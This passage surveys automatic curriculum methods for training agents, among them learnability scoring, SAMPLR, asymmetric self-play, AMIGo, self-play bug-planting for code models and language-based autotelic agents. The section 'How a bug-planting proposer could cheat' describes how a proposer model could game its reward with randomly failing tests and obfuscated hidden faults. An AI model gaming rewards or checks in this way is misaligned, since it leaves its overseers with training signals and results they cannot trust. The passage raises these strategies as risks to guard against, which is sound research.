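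SFL did best on this test in all the settings where the researchers reported it:

- With one robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst ones.
- In Minigrid, which has mazes like PAIRED's, most methods also did about equally well on hand-drawn layouts, and SFL was significantly better on the worst cases.
- In XLand-Minigrid, where each task combines a goal with rules about how objects behave, SFL beat PLR and random selection with the same computing time.

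In the fourth domain, JaxNav with four robots, the researchers evaluated the methods on hand-drawn maps and 100 random ones instead of using the worst-case test. SFL did better than training on random levels, but none of the earlier methods did.

The extra runs are relatively quick because the solver doesn't learn from them and thousands can run in parallel. Training one robot took about 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR and 84 with robust PLR. A slower simulator would make SFL less attractive.

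Further tests suggested that the score was the main problem. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL. Even treating every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 100% as equally good beat the older methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though SFL did better. In JaxNav, a designer would see only small differences between the levels, with SFL's having slightly longer paths and slightly fewer walls than PLR's. The most learnable levels involved a lot of turning and tight manoeuvring, which a wall count doesn't measure.

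True regret also worked well where the researchers could compute it. In single-robot JaxNav, they restricted SFL's procedure to solvable levels and scored each level 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. This score matched learnability on both the worst-case test and the hand-drawn maps. It did badly when impossible levels were included, because their success rate of 0 gave them the highest score. Monette and colleagues later found that their own method did best on the worst-case test in Minigrid when it used true regret. These results support PAIRED's objective, but designers need a way to compute regret, or at least to check that each level is solvable.

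### Coin flips and partial success

Learnability can stay high on levels where the solver can't improve. In the T-maze described earlier, the solver can only guess, so it succeeds half the time and the maze's learnability stays at 0.25, the highest possible value. If the generator can produce many such levels, they will fill SFL's store. PVL and MaxMC have the same problem even with accurate value predictions. In the simple case above, PVL would stay at 0.25 and MaxMC at 0.5.

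The formula also assumes that every attempt either passes or fails, so it doesn't fit a racing task in which a driver can cover 70% of the track. Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to pass-or-fail tasks without randomness. For other tasks, they suggest that the variance of the solver's scores might replace p(1 − p). The two are equal when every score is 0 or 1.

Monette and colleagues tried a version of this. In several domains, they found, scores also varied a lot on levels where the solver did very badly, so variance alone would favor levels that were too hard. Their generalised score is

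s = σ × N(m; μ, τ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the solver's scores on the level and m is their mean. N is a bell curve centred on μ, the average score over all stored levels, with a width set by τ, the spread of the levels' means. A level therefore ranks high if results on it vary and its average is close to typical. In Craftax, a complex survival game, this score beat PLR with MaxMC. It handles partial success, but Monette and colleagues still restrict it to tasks without randomness. A coin-flip level with a typical average would continue to rank near the top.

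They also addressed the lack of a guarantee that training converges. Their method adjusts the probability of choosing each stored level in small steps, with a bonus for keeping the choices varied. They proved that this method finds a policy that small changes can hardly improve. However, the proof covers regret but not learnability, and the version they tested drops some of the proof's assumptions.

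In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) still aim to estimate regret. They break it into parts and argue that PVL captures only the error in the value function. Their score adds the error of a second model, which predicts what the solver will observe next. It also adds co-learnability, which measures how much the estimated regret of the levels replayed next falls after practice on a given level. With the same number of updates in mazes, TRACED took 6% more time than ACCEL and solved 22% more mazes.

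It's less clear how TRACED would handle randomness. No model can learn to predict a fair coin flip, so the new error term could make random levels look useful indefinitely. Co-learnability might offset this, because practice at guessing random outcomes shouldn't help much on other levels.

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores levels without estimating regret or success. It makes a trial update on each new level and scores the level by the squared size of the change in the policy's parameters. For a small step in the direction that most improves the result, this score is proportional to the expected improvement on that level. In Minigrid, PACE averaged 96.4% over the middle half of the test results, compared with 80.8% for the best competing method. But parameters can also change without progress, for example after a lucky guess, so PACE may have trouble with coin-flip levels too.

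### When practice distorts the odds

Chance can waste a solver's training time, and it can also bias what the solver learns. If a curriculum chooses some situations more often than they occur in reality, a solver that can't see which situation it is in will learn the wrong odds. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their example is a self-driving car that can't see ice. If training concentrates on icy roads because they are hard, the car may learn to drive very slowly in good weather.

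They demonstrated the problem with a game in which the solver crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the solver can't tell which. Eating the apple scores 3 if it is correct, and eating the banana scores 10 if it is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time, so always eating the apple averages 2.1 and always eating the banana averages 3. But if the curriculum makes the apple correct in 80% of levels, the averages become 2.4 and 2, and the solver should switch to apples. Robust PLR kept changing which fruit was usually correct, because this kept regret high, and it did worse than training on random levels.

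The simplest correction is to let the curriculum choose the rooms but draw the correct fruit at its real frequency. This worked well because the fruit matters only at the very end. In the driving task, drawing ice at its real frequency would give the solver little practice on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the solver learns from them. At each moment, a second simulator copies the car's position and motion, then redraws the ice according to its real odds, given what the solver has experienced so far. The solver acts on what it sees in the first simulator and learns from what happens in the second.

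They trained drivers on simple tracks with little ice, then tested them on Formula 1 tracks with various amounts. The table gives average scores.

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with real ice odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real odds (about 6% on average) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
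| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as the simple correction under real conditions and better on icier tracks. Ordinary robust PLR did worst throughout. It had chosen tracks with less ice than random selection did, so the problem was not that it had made the driver too cautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it favored dry tracks because drivers could get more reward on them, which raised the estimated regret there.

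SAMPLR corrects the odds that the solver learns, but a system that picks levels by score can still pick coin-flip levels. SAMPLR also needs a simulator that can return to any exact state, and designers who know how often the chance events happen. The rules of a dice game give those frequencies, but designers have to use data to estimate how often real roads are icy. If the estimate is wrong, SAMPLR will train the solver for the wrong odds.

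## Asymmetric self-play: one agent that sets goals for another

In the mazes of the previous sections, the proposer changes the walls, but the solver's goal is always to reach a marked square. In asymmetric self-play, the designers supply the environment, and the proposer sets goals in it by acting there first. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the scheme with two policies, called Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body. Alice, the proposer, acts for a while and then chooses a "stop" action, which hands control to Bob, the solver.

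The game has two versions. In the reverse version, Bob must return the environment to the state in which Alice started. In the repeat version, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. In both, checking whether Bob succeeded only requires comparing two states, so nobody has to write a separate reward for each goal.

### Quick for Alice, slow for Bob

If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

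R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is a scaling factor. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps that Alice left in the episode.

One test environment was a maze with a light switch and a second switch that opens a door. Episodes there lasted at most 80 steps, and γ was 0.1. The table applies those settings to four invented tasks.

| Alice's task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
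|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk a short way | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Flip the light switch | 10 | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Flip the light switch and open the door | 15 | 65 (fails) | 5 | −6.5 |
| Do both, then walk to a far corner | 35 | 45 (fails) | 1 | −4.5 |

Alice gets no reward for a task that Bob completes just as fast. Bob fails both of the last two tasks, but Alice gets more reward for the shorter one, because each extra step adds to Alice's time and leaves fewer steps for Bob. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. PAIRED's regret similarly favours the easiest unsolved maze, but PAIRED needs an antagonist to show that the maze can be solved.

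In the maze experiment, Alice at first touched no objects, then set tasks involving one, then two, then three. An Alice that acted at random never set a task involving more than one.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that, at equilibrium, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states, provided the environment is small and predictable and either every action can be undone or the environment can be reset. Alice must earn zero reward at equilibrium, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was taking longer than necessary on some task and could improve. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice was not setting, she could switch to it, perform it by the fastest route and earn a positive reward, so this would not be an equilibrium.

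### Reachable, but not necessarily useful

In the repeat version, Alice shows that the goal is reachable by reaching it first. Bob has the same body and starting point, so the same actions will work for him unless chance changes their results. In the reverse version, the goal is guaranteed to be reachable only if the environment is reversible. Alice could exploit any change that is quick to make and slow to undo, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues note that she might then concentrate on that one change.

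Alice may reach states that no one wants Bob to reach. The researchers saw this when they trained a simulated worm that would later have to swim towards apples and away from bombs. Alice came to prefer one direction and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. They explain that Alice's reward favours finding the single hardest task for Bob over covering the whole range of hard tasks. The equilibrium argument rules this out only in theory, because real training changes policies in small steps and the agents may never try the neglected tasks. The researchers suggest training several Alices and penalising them for behaving alike.

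Designers can also make self-play more or less useful through details that seem minor. In the maze, the target task always began with the light off, and the agent had to turn it on. When the light was off at the start of only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse version helped a lot because Alice often turned the light off and Bob had to turn it back on. The repeat version did poorly because Bob usually started with the light on and got little practice with the switch.

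### A robot arm that learns from its proposer

Sukhbaatar and colleagues used self-play to speed up learning on a task they had chosen. OpenAI's robotics team tested whether an agent could learn from self-play alone. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), Alice and Bob each control a simulated robot arm at a table of objects. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement becomes the goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement and must get every object to within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its position and rotation in the goal. Alice sets up to five goals per episode, each building on the last.

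The designers restricted the goals Alice could set, although the paper's abstract describes the goals as discovered "without any human priors". A filter ends the episode if Alice has moved nothing or knocked something off the table. Alice gets 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails, and loses 3 if any object ends up outside the area that the camera can see and the arm can reach. This penalty discourages out-of-area goals but doesn't rule them out, because one that Bob fails still earns Alice 3 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary goal that Bob achieves.

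Alice's reward no longer depends on time. The researchers found that this simpler rule worked about as well as the 2017 formula. But it removes Alice's incentive to prefer the easiest goal that Bob fails, so Bob needs another way to learn from goals that are far too hard.

That help comes from Alice's recorded actions. When Bob fails to reach a goal, the algorithm labels Alice's actions as a demonstration of how to reach it and trains Bob to imitate them, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Plappert and colleagues call this Alice behavioral cloning. It skips goals that Bob achieved, because Alice may have reached them clumsily or by accident. It also limits how far each round of imitation can change Bob's policy.

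People designed the test tasks, and Bob never trained on them. With one or two blocks, the tasks were to push them, flip them, lift one into the air and stack them. Bob learned all four. The researchers also trained agents directly on a mixture of these tasks, and those agents did much worse, even with hand-made curricula:

- With no curriculum, the agent made no progress.
- When the distance to the goal grew gradually, the agent learned only to push and flip a single block.
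- When lifting and stacking became gradually more common, it learned nothing.
- With all the curricula combined, it still couldn't lift or stack.

The researchers say they spent a lot of time improving these curricula. Alice also found goals they had not thought of, such as lifting several blocks at once, or building a tower and steadying it with a joint of the arm.

A larger version used up to ten objects of varied shapes in training. Bob could then set a table, place chess pieces beside a board and solve simple puzzles with objects it had never encountered, though with uneven success. Capturing rolling balls, assembling a rainbow from curved pieces and stacking more than three blocks remained difficult.

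Removing one component at a time showed that Bob needed to see how Alice had reached a goal, because proof that it was reachable was not enough for him to learn from it. Without her demonstrations, Bob failed every test task. Removing the limit on imitation made learning somewhat slower and less stable, and imitating Alice on every goal, including those Bob had achieved, made flipping unstable. Bob also learned much more slowly with one goal per episode instead of five.

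The method requires a simulator, because Bob must start from exactly the same arrangement as Alice.

### AMIGo: naming a goal without reaching it

A proposer that must reach every goal first can't set goals beyond its own ability. In *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020), the proposer, called the teacher, never acts in the environment. At the start of an episode, it looks at a grid of rooms, doors, keys and boxes and picks one tile. The solver, called the student, must change what is on that tile, for example by stepping onto it, picking up a key or opening a door. The student also earns a reward for completing the environment's own task, such as reaching a ball in a locked room.

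The teacher receives +0.7 if the student takes at least t\* steps to reach the goal, and −0.3 if the student reaches it sooner or not at all. Each time the student reaches ten goals in a row, taking more than t\* steps for each, t\* rises by one. Suppose t\* is 8. The teacher receives −0.3 for a tile the student reaches in 5 steps, +0.7 for one it reaches in 12, and −0.3 for one behind a wall the student can't pass. As the student gets faster, it may reach the 12-step tile in 7 steps, and the teacher then has to find a harder tile to receive +0.7.

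The teacher may name a tile that the student cannot reach. It learns only through penalties which kinds of tile the student tends not to reach. The reward also depends only on the time the student takes, so a tile reached late by luck brings as much reward as one that required finding the right key.

Campero and colleagues counter this by tying the teacher to a task that the designers chose. The teacher shares the reward whenever the student completes that task. Otherwise, they explain, a student that became good at the task would push the teacher to set goals elsewhere. The teacher also earns a bonus for naming tiles whose contents change between episodes, which directs it towards doors and keys. Without either bonus, AMIGo learned the two easiest of six tasks more slowly and earned no reward on the other four. The researchers also tried rewards that varied smoothly with the number of steps,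 but these often led to "rabbit holes", in which the teacher settled on goals that didn't help with the designers' task.

With both bonuses, AMIGo averaged 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17 on the three hardest tasks, where a perfect score is just under 1. The best competing method scored 0.23 on the first of these, and none scored above zero on the other two. AMIGo's results varied a lot between runs, and it solved the hardest task in only one of five. Asymmetric self-play, using Sukhbaatar and colleagues' code for the reverse version, scored zero on all six tasks, although it learned in simpler grids. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) extended AMIGo's teacher to goals stated in words.

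### Tasks that come with an answer

In recent systems for language-model agents, the proposer again knows a solution to the task it sets. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) cites the Alice and Bob scheme as a precursor. Its proposer writes an instruction for a tool-using agent, code that checks solutions, an example solution, and some failed attempts that the code should reject. If the example solution passes the check, this shows that the task is feasible, much as Alice's actions show that her goal can be reached.

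In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer starts from a known answer and writes a question for a search agent, the solver. The proposer's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that fail. Because the question may not lead to the known answer, the method also requires that the solver can find that answer when given retrieved documents.

In a close software parallel to the reverse game, the proposer breaks a working program and the solver has to repair it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model in both roles. The designers supply real code repositories and the software needed to run them, but no bug reports or instructions for running tests.

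The proposer explores a repository, finds out how to run its tests and submits two changes. One introduces a bug, and the other removes or weakens the tests that would catch it. The solver receives the broken program and the missing tests, which specify what the repaired program must do. The original code passes those tests, so a solution exists. The designers erase the repository's history first so the solver can't look up the solution.

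An admission filter runs the code to check each bug. Enough tests must pass before the change and fail after it, and undoing the change in any one file must make at least one failing test pass, which excludes irrelevant edits. The solver then makes several attempts, typically eight. If s is the share that succeed, the proposer's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the checks,
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

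One success in eight earns the proposer about 0.78, and four in eight earn 0.1.

Wei and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters through self-play, then tested it on real software problems described in ordinary language, which it had not practised. Its success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, and by 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outperformed a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests.

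The instructions to the proposer had more effect than the difficulty reward. When prompted only to introduce bugs, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. Telling it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and alternating this with undoing past changes from the repository's history worked best. Rewarding the proposer for any valid bug, regardless of difficulty, made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn what makes a bug suitably hard.

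### How a bug-planting proposer could cheat

Wei and colleagues also describe how a sufficiently capable proposer could collect its reward without teaching the solver anything. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to give consistent results would not fully prevent this, since a test could compute its result from the text of the solver's code, so that results would still vary between attempts in a way that looks arbitrary. If the tests were fixed, the proposer could hide random failures in the program and scramble the code so thoroughly that nobody could find them.

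A less devious proposer could keep using one kind of bug and adjust how well it hides it, or combine several moderate problems until the success rate was right. The researchers present these strategies as theoretical. They advise basing tasks on many real repositories and keeping the proposer close to its initial instructions, which means deliberately not training it to play the game as well as it could.

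Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, measured a milder failure that did occur. They trained a smaller model to plant and fix bugs in short Python programs, and rewarded it for bugs of intermediate difficulty. The model's success on realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited. The planted bugs were valid and hard, but they had drifted away from the mistakes that programmers and language models make. No test suite can detect this drift, because tests check only whether a program works.

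Their remedy uses 900 reference bugs. The proposer earns a bonus for changes that resemble these bugs, and the solver sometimes practises on them directly. Together, the two measures raised the average success rate from 29.1% with ordinary self-play to 36.1%; it was 25.8% before any training. Either measure alone added less than two points. The choice of reference bugs also affected what the solver became good at, as these success rates show.

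| Reference bugs | Human-written bugs | AI errors edited by people | Errors by Qwen-7B | Errors by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary self-play) | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Written or edited by people | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% |
| Made by language models | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% |
| All four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

Choi and colleagues saw gains with as few as 50 reference bugs, so designers can steer this kind of self-play with fairly few examples.

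A planted bug can also be solvable in principle but too hard to learn from. In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the solver made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It always failed on 47 and always succeeded on 3, so 79.4% of the bugs gave reinforcement learning no mix of successes and failures to compare. In OpenAI's robot study, Bob could still learn from Alice's actions in such cases, because they led from his starting point to the goal. A bug-planter's actions turn working code into broken code and don't show how to find the fault.

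Liang and colleagues therefore added a stronger, frozen model as a demonstrator, which fixed 17 of the 47 bugs at least once. In the full method, the solver imitates the demonstrator's repairs on bugs that the solver never fixes but the demonstrator fixes reliably. It then uses reinforcement learning on bugs that it sometimes fixes but the demonstrator fixes more often. The proposer earns a reward for bugs in either group. The full method raised success on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play without a demonstrator reached 29.1%, and adding demonstrations without this way of choosing and rewarding bugs reached 29.9%.

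## IMAGINE and LMA3: goals that agents compose in language

Alice sets Bob a goal by arranging blocks, and AMIGo's teacher sets one by naming a tile. An autotelic agent can also represent its goals as sentences, such as "grow green tree" or "cook two red ingredients". One sentence can describe many states of the world, and changing a word gives a new goal. People can read the goals and talk to the agent about them.

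Autotelic agents learn from intrinsic motivation, an internal reward for things like novelty or progress, instead of a reward for doing a job. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, point out that an agent deciding everything for itself, without regard for people's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose letting the agent choose its goals while people influence how it represents those goals or which ones it picks. Language is one way for people to exert that influence.

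### A partner that only describes

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that learns its goals from descriptions. The agent controls a hand in a flat simulated world. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types of animals, plants, furniture and supplies. The hand can move, grasp objects, and make living things grow by bringing them supplies. Animals grow with food or water, but plants grow only with water.

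A program plays the part of a human caregiver. The agent starts each episode by choosing a goal, and the program puts the necessary objects in the scene along with some distracting ones. The program never gives orders or rewards. When the episode ends, it describes what the agent did, for example "you grasp red cat". The agent drops the "you" and adds "grasp red cat" to its list of goals.

The agent also uses the descriptions to train its success detector. It treats the final scene as a success for every goal the partner mentioned and as a failure for every other goal it knows. A neural network learns from these examples to predict whether a sentence is true of a scene. Its prediction becomes the agent's reward, so the agent can practise goals when the partner is absent.

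The agent then makes new goals by recombining old ones. If two known goals differ by a single word, the recombination rule treats the two words as interchangeable. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" make "grasp" and "grow" interchangeable, so "grasp green tree" yields "grow green tree". The partner never mentions growing plants, but the agent can achieve this goal with water. The same swap turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp", which the agent can't achieve, because the rule compares only words and doesn't check whether the object can grow.

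Applying the rule to all the partner's sentences produces 136 new ones. Of these, 56 are achievable goals that the researchers had held back for testing. A dozen make no sense, such as "grasp red blue thing". The rest are well formed but impossible, and most of them involve growing furniture or supplies.

### What imagination added

The researchers held back 64 of the world's 256 achievable goals. Agents that could imagine goals succeeded in 76% of attempts at these goals, compared with 51% for agents that could not.

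Some of the gain came from agents correcting their behavior as they pursued goals they had imagined, such as growing a plant. Before they imagined any goals, agents told to grow a plant brought it food and water equally often, as they would for an animal. Once they set themselves this goal, the learned reward function rewarded them only for bringing water, and they gradually switched to it. The reward function could probably detect plant growth because growth appears as a change in size, whatever the object.

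The gain from imagination depended on the design of the agent's network. IMAGINE's policy applies the same small network to each object, which helps it transfer skills between objects. Agents whose policy processed the whole scene at once succeeded at about 15% of the held-back goals with imagination and 17% without it.

Imagination also made agents explore more. They interacted more often with objects in ways relevant to the held-back goals. They also took food and water to furniture, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child feeding a doll and consider useful exploration, though a designer who wanted an agent to tend plants might see it as wasted practice.

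They also varied the imagined goals:

- When agents imagined only achievable goals, they did about as well on the held-back goals as with the recombination rule.
- With half of the rule's goals removed at random, they still did significantly better than without imagination. They also improved on similar goals that they had not imagined.
- When the researchers added a random string of words for each imagined goal outside the test set, the agents no longer did significantly better than those without imagination.

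Impossible goals that resembled real ones therefore did little harm, but nonsense goals were harmful. The researchers suggest training several reward functions and dropping any goal on which the functions disagree, but left this for future work.

Agents with imagination did as well with a partner in a random 10% of episodes as agents without imagination did with a partner in every episode. They did even better when the partner was present only in the first 10% of episodes.

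### Which descriptions help

IMAGINE's partner described everything the agent achieved, but only with the 192 sentences the designers had not held back. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens without such a limit. The researchers used the kitchen in ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science that offers around 800 actions at each step. A goal is a phrase such as "a substance called water", and the agent achieves it when that exact phrase appears in the game's description of the room. The researchers wanted the agent to learn 14 goals that lead up to freezing and boiling water.

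The table gives average scores over ten runs. Hard goals are those for which the agent needs to get water first.

| Set-up | All 14 goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Partner mentions only the 14 goals | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Partner mentions everything achieved | 0 | 0 |
| No descriptions | 4.2 | 0 |
| 100 nonsense goals added | 67.7 | 42.0 |
| Agent favors goals it sometimes achieves, then explores further | 87.3 | 76.4 |

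With the partner that mentioned everything, the agent collected about 50,000 goals, including many about containers inside other containers. The 14 useful goals were such a small share of the collection that the agent hardly ever practised them. The researchers stopped these runs halfway.

Without descriptions, the agent aimed at the 14 goals directly but almost never reached one, so it had little to learn from. It also lacked a memory system that replays rare successes more often. But an agent that lacked only the extra replay scored 50.3, so the missing descriptions probably explain most of the drop.

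The nonsense goals, such as "a substance called" followed by a made-up word, made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the IMAGINE result, possibly because ScienceWorld's exact text match never rewards a nonsense goal, whereas IMAGINE's learned reward function might.

### A language model as the partner

In both studies, people decided what was worth describing. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, handed this decision to ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version. Their agent, LMA3, plays a text game in a kitchen with tools, furniture and seven ingredients, and each episode lasts 25 actions. The language model has three jobs, each with its own prompt:

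- As relabeller, it reads the log of an episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one.
- As goal generator, it reads the previous episode's log and up to 60 goals the agent has reached before. It then writes a harder goal and breaks it into two to four of the known ones. The generator starts work after 4,000 episodes, and until then the agent picks at random from goals it has already reached.
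- As reward function, it reads the log and decides whether the agent achieved the main goal, each subgoal and each goal on the relabeller's list.

For example, the generator proposed serving a roasted sliced yellow potato with a fried diced green apple. It divided this goal into dicing and frying the apple, slicing the potato, and cooking the potato in the oven.

LMA3 learns simply by memorising sequences of actions. For each goal, it stores the shortest sequence that seemed to achieve it. To pursue a new goal, it chains stored sequences together, sometimes cuts the last one short, and then acts at random. This works because the kitchen is identical in every episode, and a memorised sequence might fail if an object such as the knife were moved.

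LMA3 found about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes. That number overstates the variety, since "grab" and "pick up" can describe the same act. The researchers therefore also grouped goals by their first word and used a measure from ecology, the Hill number:

D(q) = (Σ pₛ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here pₛ is the share of goals that start with word s. D(0) is the number of different first words, and rare words count less as q rises toward 1. If 90% of goals start with "cook" and 10% with "hide", D(0) is 2 but D(1) is only about 1.4. LMA3 scored higher on these diversity measures than versions with parts removed. Its goal generator still mostly proposed recipes, which the researchers attribute to the narrowness of the kitchen setting.

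To check whether the agent learned anything people might want, the LMA3 paper used 69 human-written goals, such as slicing a yellow potato, that the agent had not been shown. An exact checking program searched the agent's stored action sequences and found ones that achieved 98% of these goals. Before this search, the agent's success rate was lower because the relabeller had sometimes described other things in the same episodes.

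### Advice in the prompt

The designers influenced the goals through the relabeller's prompt, in which they asked for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" and gave 11 examples. In one version, the examples were simple, like "roast a white onion". In the other, people wrote more elaborate ones, such as "use the oven for the second time" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it".

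The elaborate examples led to a lasting increase in the diversity of goals. More of the goals combined several actions, and slightly more used general words like "container". The agent could achieve 98% of the 69 hand-written goals with the advice and 99% without it. A few examples were enough to change the style of thousands of goals, but the designers could not predict the individual goals LMA3 found, such as "waste food".

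### Mistakes in the reward

Colas and colleagues compared the language model's rewards with human judgements of 100 episodes. The model accepted 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes.

The effect of these error rates depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose it attempts 1,000 goals and achieves 100. The model would accept 91 of these successes, but it would also accept 81 of the 900 failures, so nearly half of the attempts it accepted would be failures. Generators that propose harder goals make this problem worse because the agent fails more often.

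Such errors could persist because LMA3 keeps the shortest sequence. If the relabeller dates a success too early and the reward function accepts it, the stored sequence stops before the agent has finished, and would replace a correct sequence because it is shorter. One example in the prompt contains the opposite error, dating the roasting of an onion to step 55 although the log shows it at step 53.

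### Choosing among thousands of goals

LMA3 doesn't keep track of which goals it is getting better at, and its designers suggested adding this. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, developed a method for doing so with very large sets of goals. A small language model acts as the agent in a text game about plants and animals, and a second copy of the model learns to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. The score for choosing a goal g is the absolute learning progress:

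ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The score uses C, the predicted chance of success, both now and a fixed number of updates ago. The table compares this score with learnability, p(1 − p), for five invented goals.

| Goal | Earlier success | Current success | Learning progress | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decided by a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Improving | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
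| Being forgotten | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Learning progress avoids the coin-flip problem that affects learnability, and it brings back goals that the agent is forgetting. But it requires two estimates of success for every goal, and repeatedly testing the agent on thousands of goals takes too much compute. MAGELLAN instead uses a predictor that generalizes across goals, so when the agent improves at one goal, the predicted success also rises for goals with similar meanings.

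The main experiment used 25,000 goals, each consisting of an instruction and a set of objects. About 80% were impossible. "Grow lion", for example, is impossible without water in the scene, because the agent needs water to obtain plants. Only 0.1% of the goals, or about 25, involved growing carnivores.

After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach at least 90% success in every category. A method that used expert-defined groups learned faster, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group that the agent could easily ignore. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the method with expert groups. MAGELLAN's error was largest for carnivores, at 0.30.

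MAGELLAN's designers defined the set of possible goals and the rule for judging success, so the agent decides only which goals to practise and when. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their results to real-world settings, because they used a small model and a controlled game.

Other language-model agents write their own tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes one and notes that its goals are still limited by its implementation or system prompt, even if the prompt is as vague as an instruction to maximize creative impact. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that task generation is a built-in stage of this agent, and examines whether agents take up such activities unprompted.

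### Can descriptions carry values?

In their 2022 paper on human-like autotelic agents, Colas and colleagues claim that agents immersed in human culture will learn its norms and values, which they could not do in isolation. They call such agents Vygotskian, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children turn conversations with adults into tools for their own thinking. Teodorescu and colleagues likewise write that language "conveys our morals and values" and can help align agents with human preferences.

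The experiments support part of this claim. A partner's descriptions shape which goals an agent can name. IMAGINE's partner never used the word "flower", so the agent could not imagine any of the eight flower goals, and its reward function was inaccurate on them. But leaving out a sentence is a much weaker control than leaving out a word. The partner never described growing a sofa, but the agent imagined it anyway because it knew the words "grow" and "sofa".

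Descriptions also don't express approval or disapproval. If a partner told IMAGINE "you broke the vase", breaking vases would become a goal. People usually say "waste food" as a criticism, but LMA3 adopted it as a goal. Sigaud and colleagues say it is an open problem how an agent could learn whether subtle feedback, such as an attitude, is positive or negative. They also note that nobody had shown IMAGINE following instructions, and that its partner gave it no incentive to prefer one goal to another.

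The learned reward function then determines what the words mean in practice. In a separate test, IMAGINE's reward function had an F1 score (which falls with both false alarms and missed successes) of 0.98 on goals the partner had described and 0.64 on held-back ones. It was therefore least reliable on new goals, the kind that imagination adds. A person reading the agent's list of goals would not see these errors. For example, one of LMA3's goals was to "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer", and if the judge accepts one knife in a drawer as tidying, the agent learns that meaning.

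Using a language model as the partner also raises the question of whose interests it represents. Colas and colleagues themselves warn that these models carry harmful biases, and that cultural knowledge can make a learner give up too early on promising ideas. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with those of 175 people. In the study's game, players repeatedly choose one of six potions and try to work out its recipe. Nobody tells them which potions to learn, and they get no extra reward for learning more.

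People explored gradually and differed a lot from each other. Most models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as the university students in the original study, helped only a little. The game is far simpler than a kitchen or a household, and the researchers say the result still needs testing in practical settings. But the result gives designers a reason to compare a language model's choice of goals with people's before using the model in their place.

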